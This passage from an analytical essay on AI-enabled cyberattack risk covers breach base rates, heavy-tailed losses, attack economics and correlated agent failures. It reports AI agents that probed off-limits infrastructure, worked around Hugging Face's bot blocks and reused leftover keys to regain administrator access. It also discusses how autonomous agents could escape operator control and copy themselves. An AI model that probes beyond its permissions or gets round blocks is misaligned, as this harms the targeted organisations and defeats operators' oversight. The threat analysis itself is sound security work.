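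The word "rare" is harder to accept, because OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. If ordinary training makes agents more likely to look for a way out, and broken tasks are common, the same combination could easily occur again.

Answering that question about causes requires access to the training records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address it. One commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US transport safety board has.

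The accident model fails when the defender tries to stop the harm, because an AI agent, unlike a chemical leak, can look for a way around the defense. When Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots, those agents started looking for workarounds.

I expect most organisations to need more than one of these models. The accident model best explains why the attack happened, but it would have been little help to Hugging Face's staff on July 11, who had to respond as if a skilled group had broken in. For a company that runs agents, the insider model is probably the most practical place to start, because it deals with access the company can restrict before anything goes wrong.

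### Tools and actors

Some researchers expect a more capable kind of attacker, which they call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). A HACCA could run a whole operation at OC3 level or above for weeks or months without human oversight. The researchers argue that it could be a tool or a threat actor in its own right.

As a tool, an autonomous AI system would let states and criminals run more attacks, faster and with fewer skilled people. It would become a threat actor if its operator lost control of it. This could happen because the system pursued something the operator hadn't intended, because an enemy manipulated it, or because many agents interacted in ways nobody predicted.

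The difference between a tool and an actor depends largely on who keeps the system running. A tool can rely on its operator for servers, money and a restart after a failure. An actor would have to obtain these for itself, coordinate its copies and avoid shutdown. But each time an operator helps a tool, they risk leaving evidence that leads back to them. An operator who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to give the tool the same abilities it would need to sustain itself if it got out of control.

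Deterrence would also work differently. States seldom do as much damage as they could, partly because they fear retaliation and partly because the damage might hurt their own interests. A system no longer under a state's control might have neither reason to hold back.

The Hugging Face agents don't fit neatly into either category. Nobody used them as a tool against Hugging Face, and they chose the target themselves. But the models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded after many of the runs ended. The agents could break in but couldn't keep themselves running. Keys and code from their activity outlasted the attack, and on July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found them and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems.

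Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the most dangerous version of such an agent will come from armed forces. States already pressure each other by threatening power, fuel and water supplies. A small state might also want a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government, as a cheaper substitute for nuclear weapons. Competition would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

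The second part of Dubber and Lazar's argument is that a cyber agent could copy itself. A robot weapon that escapes human control will run out of fuel and ammunition, so they consider a single rogue platform "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. Copies of a cyber agent could spread across many networks, and defenders could never be sure they had found the last one. By this standard, the Hugging Face intrusion was still an accident, because it didn't outlive the machines that ran it.

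Dubber and Lazar thought the AI tools available when they wrote could handle every stage of the Kill Chain except the last, where the attacker decides what to do inside the network. The Hugging Face agents have since made many of those decisions themselves. That is good evidence for the part of the argument about autonomy, but much weaker evidence for the part about copying.

### Are self-sustaining agents still speculative?

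The main objection is that an agent needs much more than hacking skill to survive by itself. It would have to find enough computing power to run a large model, pay for it or steal it without anyone noticing, and keep pursuing the same goals for months. Meanwhile, its developer and several governments would be trying to shut it down. People who take HACCAs seriously accept much of this and expect that early ones might not last long enough to do great damage.

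Dubber and Lazar answer two versions of the objection. The first is that AI agents are too fragile. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield because traffic follows published rules, and that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. The second is that copying a large model would be too conspicuous. They reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without being detected promptly.

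Neither reply fully resolves the difficulty. The worms were a few hundred kilobytes in size and could run on almost any vulnerable computer, whereas a large AI model needs specialised hardware for as long as it operates. Copying a model unnoticed is also easier than running it unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that spreading a model across distant machines would slow it down and make it harder to coordinate, but they think well-funded states could solve these engineering problems within a few years.

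They also doubt that a treaty would prevent this. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't prove which ones it has without revealing the flaws they exploit. Leaked code also spreads in a way that nuclear material doesn't.

A better reply to the objection is that agents may become able to support themselves without any clear sign, and could become hard to shut down soon afterward. Reliable shutdown controls are difficult to design because they have to resist both the agent and any enemy who wants to use them. This is a reason to start work on controls early, but it isn't evidence that self-sustaining agents are likely. An analyst who includes one in a threat model should label it as a possibility with no recorded cases.

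## What past attack rates count

A threat model identifies the attackers a company could face, but not how often to expect them. Insurers and security planners estimate that frequency with base rates, which divide the number of events by exposure. For example, 30 breaches in a year among 1,000 freight companies give a rate of 0.03 breaches per company per year. The event count and the exposure figure can each be wrong, and the rate can be misleading even when both are correct.

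Some events are never recorded. If the freight companies had another 30 breaches that they didn't report, the true rate is 0.06. Reporting habits can also change. If the real number of breaches stays at 60 but the share that companies report rises from 50% to 75%, the recorded number rises from 30 to 45, a 50% increase.

Exposure is often unknown. An analyst who collects breach reports from security firms can count the reports, but may not know how many companies the firms would have heard about if those companies had been breached. Thirty breaches give a rate of 0.03 if that number is 1,000, but 0.01 if it is 3,000.

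The reference class may also combine companies with very different rates. If 20 of the 30 breaches happened at the 100 largest freight companies, the rate is 0.2 for them and about 0.011 for the other 900, so the average of 0.03 is too low for the largest companies and too high for the rest.

Finally, the process that produces attacks can change. Google recorded 127 software flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, or about 85 per eight months. It recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). A forecast based on the 2025 rate would have been about 40% too low.

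### One campaign in five records

In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes one campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, starting four days after the flaws became public. The attacker likely used AI tools to build the exploits and the list of targets.

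The campaign could count as hundreds of events, two or none, depending on which record is used. The broadest public record is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, part of an annual series from the American telecoms company Verizon. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

| Record | What it counts | What the PaperCut campaign would add |
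|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Incidents and breaches known to its contributors | One for each victim that a contributor knows about |
| CISA's list | Flaws with evidence of exploitation | Two |
| Insurance data | Claims | One for each insured victim that claims |
| Police data | Complaints | One for each victim that reports the crime |
| Google's zero-day counts | Flaws exploited before a patch was public | None, unless someone had used the flaws earlier |

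Verizon's 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 31,000 incidents, more than 22,000 of them breaches. Almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurance brokers, send cases to Verizon. An incident is any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. It becomes a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party.

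The previous edition had 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The next edition had about 80% more breaches, which SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) describes as "nearly double", but only about 41% more incidents, so breaches went from 55% of all incidents to 71%. Intruders may have become more successful, or the contributors may have sent in a different mix of cases. The totals don't show which. They also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many organisations the contributors would have heard from if something had gone wrong.

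Comparisons between industries have a similar problem. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists 3,809 incidents in finance, of which 1,300 (34%) were breaches, and 1,492 in healthcare, of which 1,438 (96%) were breaches. Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules and outside scrutiny can affect such figures, so the gap doesn't show that hospitals are nearly three times worse than banks at keeping an incident from becoming a breach.

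The period the report covers includes the GTG-1002 campaign of September 2025 but not the Hugging Face intrusion. Some of the report's findings on attackers' use of AI come from the Anthropic study of banned accounts, as Guru and colleagues explain, so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

CISA's list of known exploited software flaws gives each flaw one entry, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to patch, but a poor basis for estimating how many organisations suffer attacks. It also leaves out intrusions that need no software flaw, such as a login with a stolen password. Verizon found that attackers got in through exploited flaws in 31% of breaches, so even a complete list of flaws would not cover most breaches.

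The list does help measure exposure. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The same number of attackers could therefore have more unfixed flaws to exploit.

**Insurance and loss data.** An insurer knows how many policies it has sold, so it has the denominator that most other records lack. But its customers aren't a random sample, because it may refuse companies with weak security and many small companies don't buy cover. The insurer's records may also miss losses below the deductible (the part the customer pays). If the freight company has a $100,000 deductible and a breach costs it $60,000, it has little reason to claim.

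Published loss figures often cover only part of the cost. Verizon reports a median ransom payment of $139,875, down from $150,000 the year before, but 69% of the ransomware victims in its data didn't pay. Those victims still had to rebuild their systems and may have lost weeks of business. The median also doesn't show how large the biggest payments were.

Police learn about a crime only if the victim notices it and reports it. The FBI had a rare chance to measure how many victims report when it secretly gained access to the ransomware group Hive's systems in 2022. FBI director Christopher Wray said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. If that share held for all ransomware, the true number of victims would be about five times the police count, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every gang, country or year.

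Police warnings about AI attacks are even harder to turn into a rate. In November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source tool that runs hacking agents, since at least August. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) lists healthcare, finance, energy and several other sectors among the targets, but does not give the number of victims.

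### Google's zero-day counts

Google's yearly zero-day counts use a clear definition. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. Google found 100 such flaws in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

The 2025 total averages 7.5 a month, which fits the rounded figure of 8 that news outlets took from a later report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). TechRadar's version, "at least 8" a month, is probably wrong, since ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives 8 as the average, and an average of 7.5 means that some months had fewer than 8. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that the average rose to 11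 for January to August 2026, with 22 in August alone.

August accounts for much of the increase. The average over the eight months was 11 zero-days a month, but without August's 22 it falls to about 9.4. That is still higher than in 2025, though not far above the 2023 average of 8.3, before AI agents could do this kind of work.

If zero-days arrived independently at 9.4 a month, most months would fall within about three of that figure, and a month with 22 would be very unlikely. But they often arrive in groups, because attackers may need to combine several flaws to get into a well-protected phone, and each flaw is counted separately. Charrier and colleagues note that chains of three or more flaws inflated the 2025 count for mobile devices. Researchers had also become better at finding whole chains, where previously they had sometimes found only one part.

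The series depends on what investigators can detect. Many routers and firewalls can't run the software that would reveal an intruder, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is too low. They also found fewer browser zero-days than in earlier years. They credit better browser security for some of the fall, but think attackers have also become better at hiding, which would lower the count too.

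The series also doesn't measure how much harm each flaw caused. In 2025, criminals used one or two zero-days in Oracle's business software to steal data from many organisations, then emailed executives to demand money. A spy agency might use a zero-day against a single person, and that would add about as much to the yearly total as the Oracle case.

### Why average losses mislead

Besides an accurate count of breaches, an insurer needs to know what the next breach will cost. Breach costs have a heavy tail, meaning that most breaches are fairly cheap but a few are enormously expensive. The average from a short record of past losses can therefore be far from the true average.

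The Pareto distribution is a standard example. It has a minimum loss, m, and an exponent, α, that sets how quickly large losses become rare. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m ÷ x)^α. When α is greater than 1, the mean loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1), and the median is m × 2^(1/α).

Suppose the smallest breach costs $100,000 and α is 1.1. The mean cost is then $1.1 million, while the median is about $188,000. About 7% of breaches cost more than the mean. The most expensive 1%, those above roughly $6.6 million, account for about 66% of all losses.

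The insurer with a record of 30 breaches has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of having seen none from the most expensive 1%. Without one, its average recorded loss would be expected to be about $380,000, roughly a third of the true mean. Since the insurer expected 1.2 breaches a year among its 40 freight companies, it would then set aside about $456,000 a year, when the true expected cost is $1.32 million. It might do well for several years before discovering the shortfall.

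The result is also very sensitive to the exponent α. The mean is 6 times the minimum if α is 1.2 and 21 times the minimum if α is 1.05. Thirty breaches are too few to distinguish reliably between these values.

Researchers have found heavy tails in breach data, although they disagree about the shape. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean, so the average would keep growing as the record got longer. Breach size must have a limit, though, because a company holds data on only so many people.

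*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined about ten years of US breaches from a public list and found that a log-normal distribution described the number of exposed records well. This means that the logarithm of the number roughly follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean, but the mean can be far above the median. For example, if the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the mean is about 7.4 (e²) times the median.

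More surprisingly, they found that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased over the decade, despite a series of record-breaking cases. When breach sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, new records occur from time to time even if the distribution hasn't changed. Breaches also clustered more than independent events would, so an unusually busy month was weak evidence of a trend.

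Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and Predicting Cyber Hacking Breaches*, challenged part of this. They excluded causes such as lost laptops and found that hacking breaches were becoming more frequent but not larger. They also found that the timing and size of past breaches helped to predict later ones, which a fixed distribution can't capture. Both studies may be right, since a total that includes careless mistakes can hide a rise in hacking. However, all of these studies measured exposed records, and the cost of a breach isn't proportional to the number of records.

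### Three rates for one hospital

Suppose a large hospital wants to know the chance that an autonomous AI attacker will breach it in the next year. Its analyst could choose from at least three reference classes.

The analyst might start with healthcare organisations in general. Verizon recorded 1,438 breaches in the sector, of which about 1,165 (81%) involved outsiders. A narrower class would be large hospitals in the same country. The analyst could also count the organisations of any kind that have suffered a known AI-run breach.

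For the first two classes, the analyst needs to know what share of breaches AI attackers carry out. The nearest published figure is from the security company Rapid7, which found AI playing an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). This figure is only a stand-in, because it is a share of reports, not of breaches, and people still chose the targets in the documented cases.

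| Reference class | Breaches per year | Organisations | Share run by AI | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare organisations | 1,165 | 100,000 (assumed) | 8% | 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100 |
| Large hospitals in one country | 24 (assumed) | 400 (assumed) | 8% | 0.48%, or 1 in 210 |
| All organisations, known AI-run breaches | 50 (assumed) | 5 million (assumed) | 100% | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

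The highest answer is 480 times the lowest. Different assumptions would change the numbers, but each class has a reasonable case behind it.

Other large hospitals are a much better match for a large hospital than the healthcare sector as a whole. Organisations across the sector hold similar data and follow similar rules, but they include dentists and nursing homes, which have smaller networks and can close for a day without endangering anyone's life. The sector does have a large number of recorded breaches, whereas the sample for large hospitals is small enough that chance alone could easily move a yearly count of 24 breaches up or down by five.

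The third class covers the right kind of attack but includes only those that someone recognised as AI-run. Victims usually can't tell whether an AI ran the attack, so the true number could be many times higher. An analyst who narrowed this class to hospitals might find no confirmed cases and wrongly calculate the risk as zero.

The 8% applies equally to the first two classes, so the fivefold gap between them comes entirely from the choice of class. I would trust the large hospitals most for the overall breach rate, which is 6% a year in this example, and treat the AI share as a separate and much less certain number. The hospital may not need the AI share. If it is deciding whether to keep offline copies of its patient records, it can use the 6% alone, because the copies help against any attacker who destroys data.

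### What the rise in 2026 can show

ITPro reports that recorded exploitation rose from an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026. Several things other than AI attackers could have caused this rise, although Google did find a system that year that ran attacks without a person involved.

Public disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If that share had stayed constant, the expected number of exploited flaws would have risen from about 12 to 25 without attackers becoming more capable or selective.

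AI may have contributed to the disclosures, but often through defenders' work. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week. AI probably affected what happened in this case, but the account contains no evidence that an AI system carried out the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google considers confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

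Small counts also fluctuate easily. Google cautions that the monthly counts can shift depending on when software makers disclose flaws, or because of a burst of activity by one group.

Google thinks attackers' use of AI may be part of the explanation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, quotes the company's researchers as saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to study patches and exploit known flaws than to discover new zero-days. That would fit a year in which the average number of zero-days rose less than the total number of exploited flaws. But attackers could also have produced this pattern by studying patches faster with ordinary tools.

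Rapid7's Christiaan Beek is more sceptical. He accepts that AI has greatly increased the discovery of flaws, but says the matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized", and cites the 8% figure. That figure is weak evidence against an AI effect, because a report mentions AI only if an investigator found signs of it, and an agent that logs in with a stolen password may leave no unusual traces.

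The clearest evidence of autonomous attacks comes from individual cases, which are hard to count. Google found one such system, exploit_agent, on a server that the operator had left exposed. The system compared web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw, then wrote and launched an exploit. The same server held data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google doesn't say how many organisations were affected or establish that one of the system's exploits led to the theft. The case shows that someone was running such a system, but we don't know how many attacks it adds to the numerator of an attack rate.

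A better test would compare products that AI should affect differently. If AI makes it easier to turn patches into attacks, exploitation should rise faster for software whose code anyone can compare before and after an update than for software whose maker fixes flaws on its own servers and publishes no code. Researchers would need to adjust for how many people use each product and how quickly they install updates.

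Investigators could also count the traces that attack agents leave. According to Help Net Security, Google finds that the current tools give up stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch. A count based on those traces would be most complete now and could fall as the agents become stealthier, even if attacks increased.

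## How cost and labour limit the number of attacks

Most targets that are vulnerable never appear in attack records because nobody attacks them. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, tried to explain this in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). At the time, nearly two billion people were using the internet, many without basic security measures, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year.

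*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) explains why an attack that works on one person can lose money when used on a million. Someone attacking one person only has to find that person's weakest point, but someone attacking a million people has to pay for the work of getting past all of them. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

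### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money needs the average attempt to pay, including the attempts that fail. The condition is

p × G > C,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt.

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of gaining $20,000, so the expected gain is $200. If each attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labour, the attacker loses $4,800 on average. If each attempt costs $50, the attacker makes $150 on average, even though the target's defences are the same. Cutting the cost from $5,000 to $50 lowers the chance of success needed to break even from 25% to 0.25%.

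Herley's 2010 paper separates attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. A scalable attack, such as a bulk phishing email, costs about the same whether it goes to a thousand people or a million. A non-scalable attack takes labour for each victim, like the man's three weeks at the freight company. The profit from N targets is

N × (p × G − c) − F,

where F is the one-off cost of preparing the attack and c is the extra cost of each target. When c is close to zero, adding targets pays even if p is tiny. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley's conclusion: "you attack everyone as often as possible."

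An attacker who has to work on each victim individually reaches far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth more than average and whose value they can see from outside. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that attackers need an efficient way of finding such victims. If only one freight company in a hundred has records worth $20,000, and the attacker can't tell which, the average gain from a successful break-in falls to $200. At a 1% chance of success, the expected gain per attack is $2, so even the $50 attack loses money.

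AI agents could make non-scalable attacks scalable. An agent can read each company's website and write a different email to each clerk, while the cost of each additional target falls towards the price of computing. This fall in cost is the main economic reason to expect many more attacks.

The condition applies only to attackers who want a profit. A state may spend more on an intrusion than any thief could earn from it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not seeking a profit, and OpenAI was paying for their computing.

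### Which stages cost the most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offer a way to test whether AI makes attacks cheaper. They choose a set of typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and identify the stages that cost attackers the most. They then test whether an AI model can do the work of those stages and estimate how much it would lower the cost of the whole attack.

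To check the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what each stage of thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach, would take to repeat. They estimated the expenses and the working days that a Google expert of median skill would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000 and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

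Weaponization, which includes building the exploit, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. The final stage, actions on objectives, took 18%. These averages are rough, since leaving out the SolarWinds espionage campaign alone lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

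Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the score is now mostly of historical interest, but the cost shares still help show what AI would have to do.

Suppose each stage took the same share of the $5,000 attack's cost as it does in these large attacks, though the shares would probably differ for a small theft. If AI made weaponization and reconnaissance free, the attack would still cost about $2,240. If AI made every stage free except the last, it would cost about $880. Both figures are well above the expected gain of $200. To cut the cost to $50, AI would have to do nearly all the work at every stage.

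### Criminal campaigns in 2026

The criminal campaigns of 2026 suggest that agents have greatly reduced the labour of finding targets and building tools. In the second quarter of the year, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of AI agents that searched for other organisations' passwords and keys. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out, and compromised thousands of credentials. The agents ran the scans, fixed errors and switched network addresses without help. CyberInsider describes the agents' instructions as text files that worked like playbooks. The attacker can reuse these files in the next campaign instead of writing new ones.

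The exploit_agent system, which Google reported on November 16, goes further by automating much of weaponization, the most expensive stage in the experts' estimates. In September, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Help Net Security reports that exploit_agent was connected to several AI models and that a comment in its settings called it a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it. The server also held scripts for removing webshells (programs for controlling a web server remotely) that other attackers had planted. Rival criminals were apparently breaking into the same sites, which would reduce the gain for each of them.

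A third campaign gives the best comparison of an agent's work with a person's, because the same operator worked both manually and through an agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the records after the agent accidentally exposed the operator's files. The operator, a Chinese speaker, ran the DeepSeek model in an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent. Together, the operator and the agent tried to exploit more than 460 targets.

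In the May 7 session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent first checked 84 systems running Langflow, an AI development tool. One ran a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because the system lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent then looked for a more promising flaw and chose one in n8n, a program for automating office tasks, which had 25,209 installations visible in China. It sampled about 100 of them, contacted about 40 and found three vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that let anyone upload a file without logging in, and the agent didn't find one on these or on more than 50 other systems.

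The autonomous part of the campaign did not fully compromise any of its targets. The operator, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The operator had deleted a list of further targets, so the number of manual successes may be higher.

Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. The case shows that such a large saving in labour may produce no successful attacks. It doesn't show that the person was the better hacker, because the manual attacks used different flaws. A person who tried the n8n exploit on the same systems would have met the same obstacle.

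Unit 42 also says that the agent failed by a narrow margin, but this is hard to judge because the agent's sample was small. Even if 50 randomly chosen systems had all responded and none had a usable form, up to about 6% of the 25,209 systems (about 1,500) could still have had one. Unit 42 thinks the agent took a sample to save computing power, so an operator with more computing power might have found victims.

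As Herley's theory would predict, the operator left the search through thousands of ordinary systems to the agent and spent several days working by hand on a government body in Malaysia.

### Paying for the model

Someone has to pay for the computing that an agent uses. Google calls the cost of good models and powerful hardware one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Attackers who pay for an ordinary account may lose it, as happened with the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. OpenAI's models refused some requests linked to the DeepSeek campaign, and OpenAI disabled an account that it believes the operator used.

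The cost also depends on how long the agent works. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. In a simple scaffold, the model rereads the whole record at every step, so the later steps cost more than the early ones. If each step adds k tokens to the record, n steps require the model to read

k × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $5. An attempt of 100 steps then uses about 5 million tokens and costs $25, while one of 1,000 steps uses about 500 million and costs $2,500. With an expected gain of $200, the short attempt pays and the long one doesn't. Better scaffolds can reduce the cost by summarising the record, but they may lose details that the agent needs later.

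Attackers can avoid paying for a model by stealing access to it, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 a day in some cases, and that the worst case reached $1 million in total. Sellers offer the stolen access on underground sites. TechRadar reports advertised prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, and that one seller, APIMart, charged five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens. In the example above, that surcharge would apply to nearly all of the 1,000-step attempt.

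Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it the entire working prompt of an agent built to run on stolen models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into them, stealing data and installing cryptocurrency-mining software. The prompt allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

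The agent also had tools for finding more exposed models and leaked keys. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec's researchers thought each break-in could supply the resources for the next, but they didn't say how many victims the agent compromised. The case is good evidence of what the operators intended, but because the decoy ran none of the attackers' tools, it is weak evidence of what the agent could achieve.

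Using stolen access to AI models in an attack isn't quite free, because the thief gives up the money it could have sold for, for example $5 per million tokens. Stolen access can also end suddenly. In one case, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the stolen credentials.

### Turning access into money

Stolen data earns nothing until someone buys it. Suppose the man in the freight story breaks into ten of his forty other targets overnight. If he needs four days to sort each company's records, find a buyer and collect the money, the ten will take him 40 days. Even with unlimited agents, he can profit from only about 90 break-ins a year. That is about five times the 17 he could have done by hand, but selling the data has replaced breaking in as the limit on his business. If other thieves are selling similar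 records, the price may also fall.

Criminals are automating some of this work. Google found a server with a dashboard that sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys in real time. Symantec's agent was supposed to set up cryptocurrency mining, which needs no buyer or negotiation but probably earns less from each computer than valuable data would.

Fidelis Security recounts an intrusion called JADEPUFFER, which the security company Sysdig assesses as the first fully documented case of an AI agent running a ransomware attack from break-in to extortion. If that assessment is right, an agent can do all the technical work and demand the ransom. The attack still makes money only if the victim pays, and most of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data didn't.

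Attackers' work inside a network may also remain slow. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* links to the security company Kaspersky's findings on attacks against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI and needed two minutes to establish themselves but three to four days to take over the network.

The noise that agents make is a bigger problem for a spy who wants to stay inside one ministry for a year than for a thief with thousands of possible targets, who can accept that many of them will notice. TechRadar reports that Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use these systems selectively, partly because the models produce false details and the tools attract attention.

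### Automated defence

Defenders can make attacks unprofitable by lowering the chance of success. If better defences cut the chance in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%, the expected gain falls from $200 to $20 and the attack, which costs $50, loses money again.

AI can help defenders by finding flaws before attackers use them. *Google’s AI agent ‘Big Sleep’ just stopped a cyberattack before it started* (Bell) describes an agent that found a serious flaw in the database software SQLite. According to Google, attackers already knew about the flaw and were close to using it. This defence also scales, because one fix can protect everyone who uses the software. But each of them has to install it, and organisations often take weeks to do so.

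Other defences exploit the agents' wide scanning. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, a threat research team, discusses deception, such as monitoring addresses on a company's network that no real machine uses. Employees have little reason to contact those addresses, so any scan of them deserves investigation. This should be cheap to set up, but Biasini warns that a full defence is expensive because defenders have to search enormous amounts of data for unusual activity, whereas an attacker needs only one way in.

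The safeguards on commercial models can also hinder defenders. Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point* says that Hugging Face had to analyse nearly 17,600 attacker actions after the July intrusion. Commercial models kept refusing to help, so its staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. A company that waits until it is under attack to find a model that will help may lose hours it needs for its response.

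### Why copies succeed or fail together

Running more copies of an agent helps an attacker less if the copies make the same mistakes. Ten attempts with a 10% chance each have the 65% chance of at least one success given earlier only if the attempts are independent. If they all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether the victim has installed a patch, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one success stays at 10%.

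With n copies that each succeed with probability p, the variance of the number of successes is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two copies. The table shows the results for 100 copies with a 10% chance each.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average successes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 10 | about 14 |
| 1 (all succeed or all fail) | 10 | 30 |

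The average is the same in every row, but the chance that all 100 copies fail is about 1 in 38,000 if they are independent and 90% if they are perfectly correlated.

Copies of one model are likely to behave similarly because they share the same training, and often the same scaffold and instructions. The DeepSeek agent chose the n8n flaw partly because the published exploit was popular on GitHub. Other copies with the same instructions would probably have chosen it too, and would have found the same web form missing.

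A trap can catch one AI model much more reliably than another, according to an experiment on companies' coding agents. Researchers at Pandex took over abandoned software addresses that companies still listed in their setup instructions for AI agents, and put test code there. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that two GPT-5 models ran the code in at least 90% of trials, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. A defender's trap might stop most copies of an attacking agent in the same way, though none of the agents in this experiment was attacking anyone.

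A mistake in the attacker's code can also spoil a whole campaign. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build a zero-day exploit and planned to use it on a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in their implementation probably interfered with that plan.

Attackers can reduce the correlation by using different models. The operator of exploit_agent had connected several models, and the DeepSeek operator had set up at least four others. Using different models reduces the correlation less if they all work from the same list of public exploits.

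If attacks are correlated, the insurer with 40 freight companies could misjudge its risk by relying on its expected average of 1.2 breaches a year. A 4% yearly chance that one campaign breaches 30 of the companies at once gives the same average, since 0.04 × 30 = 1.2. The insurer would then pay nothing in most years, but face 30 claims in the same week when a campaign succeeded.

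## Multiplying past rates to estimate AI risk

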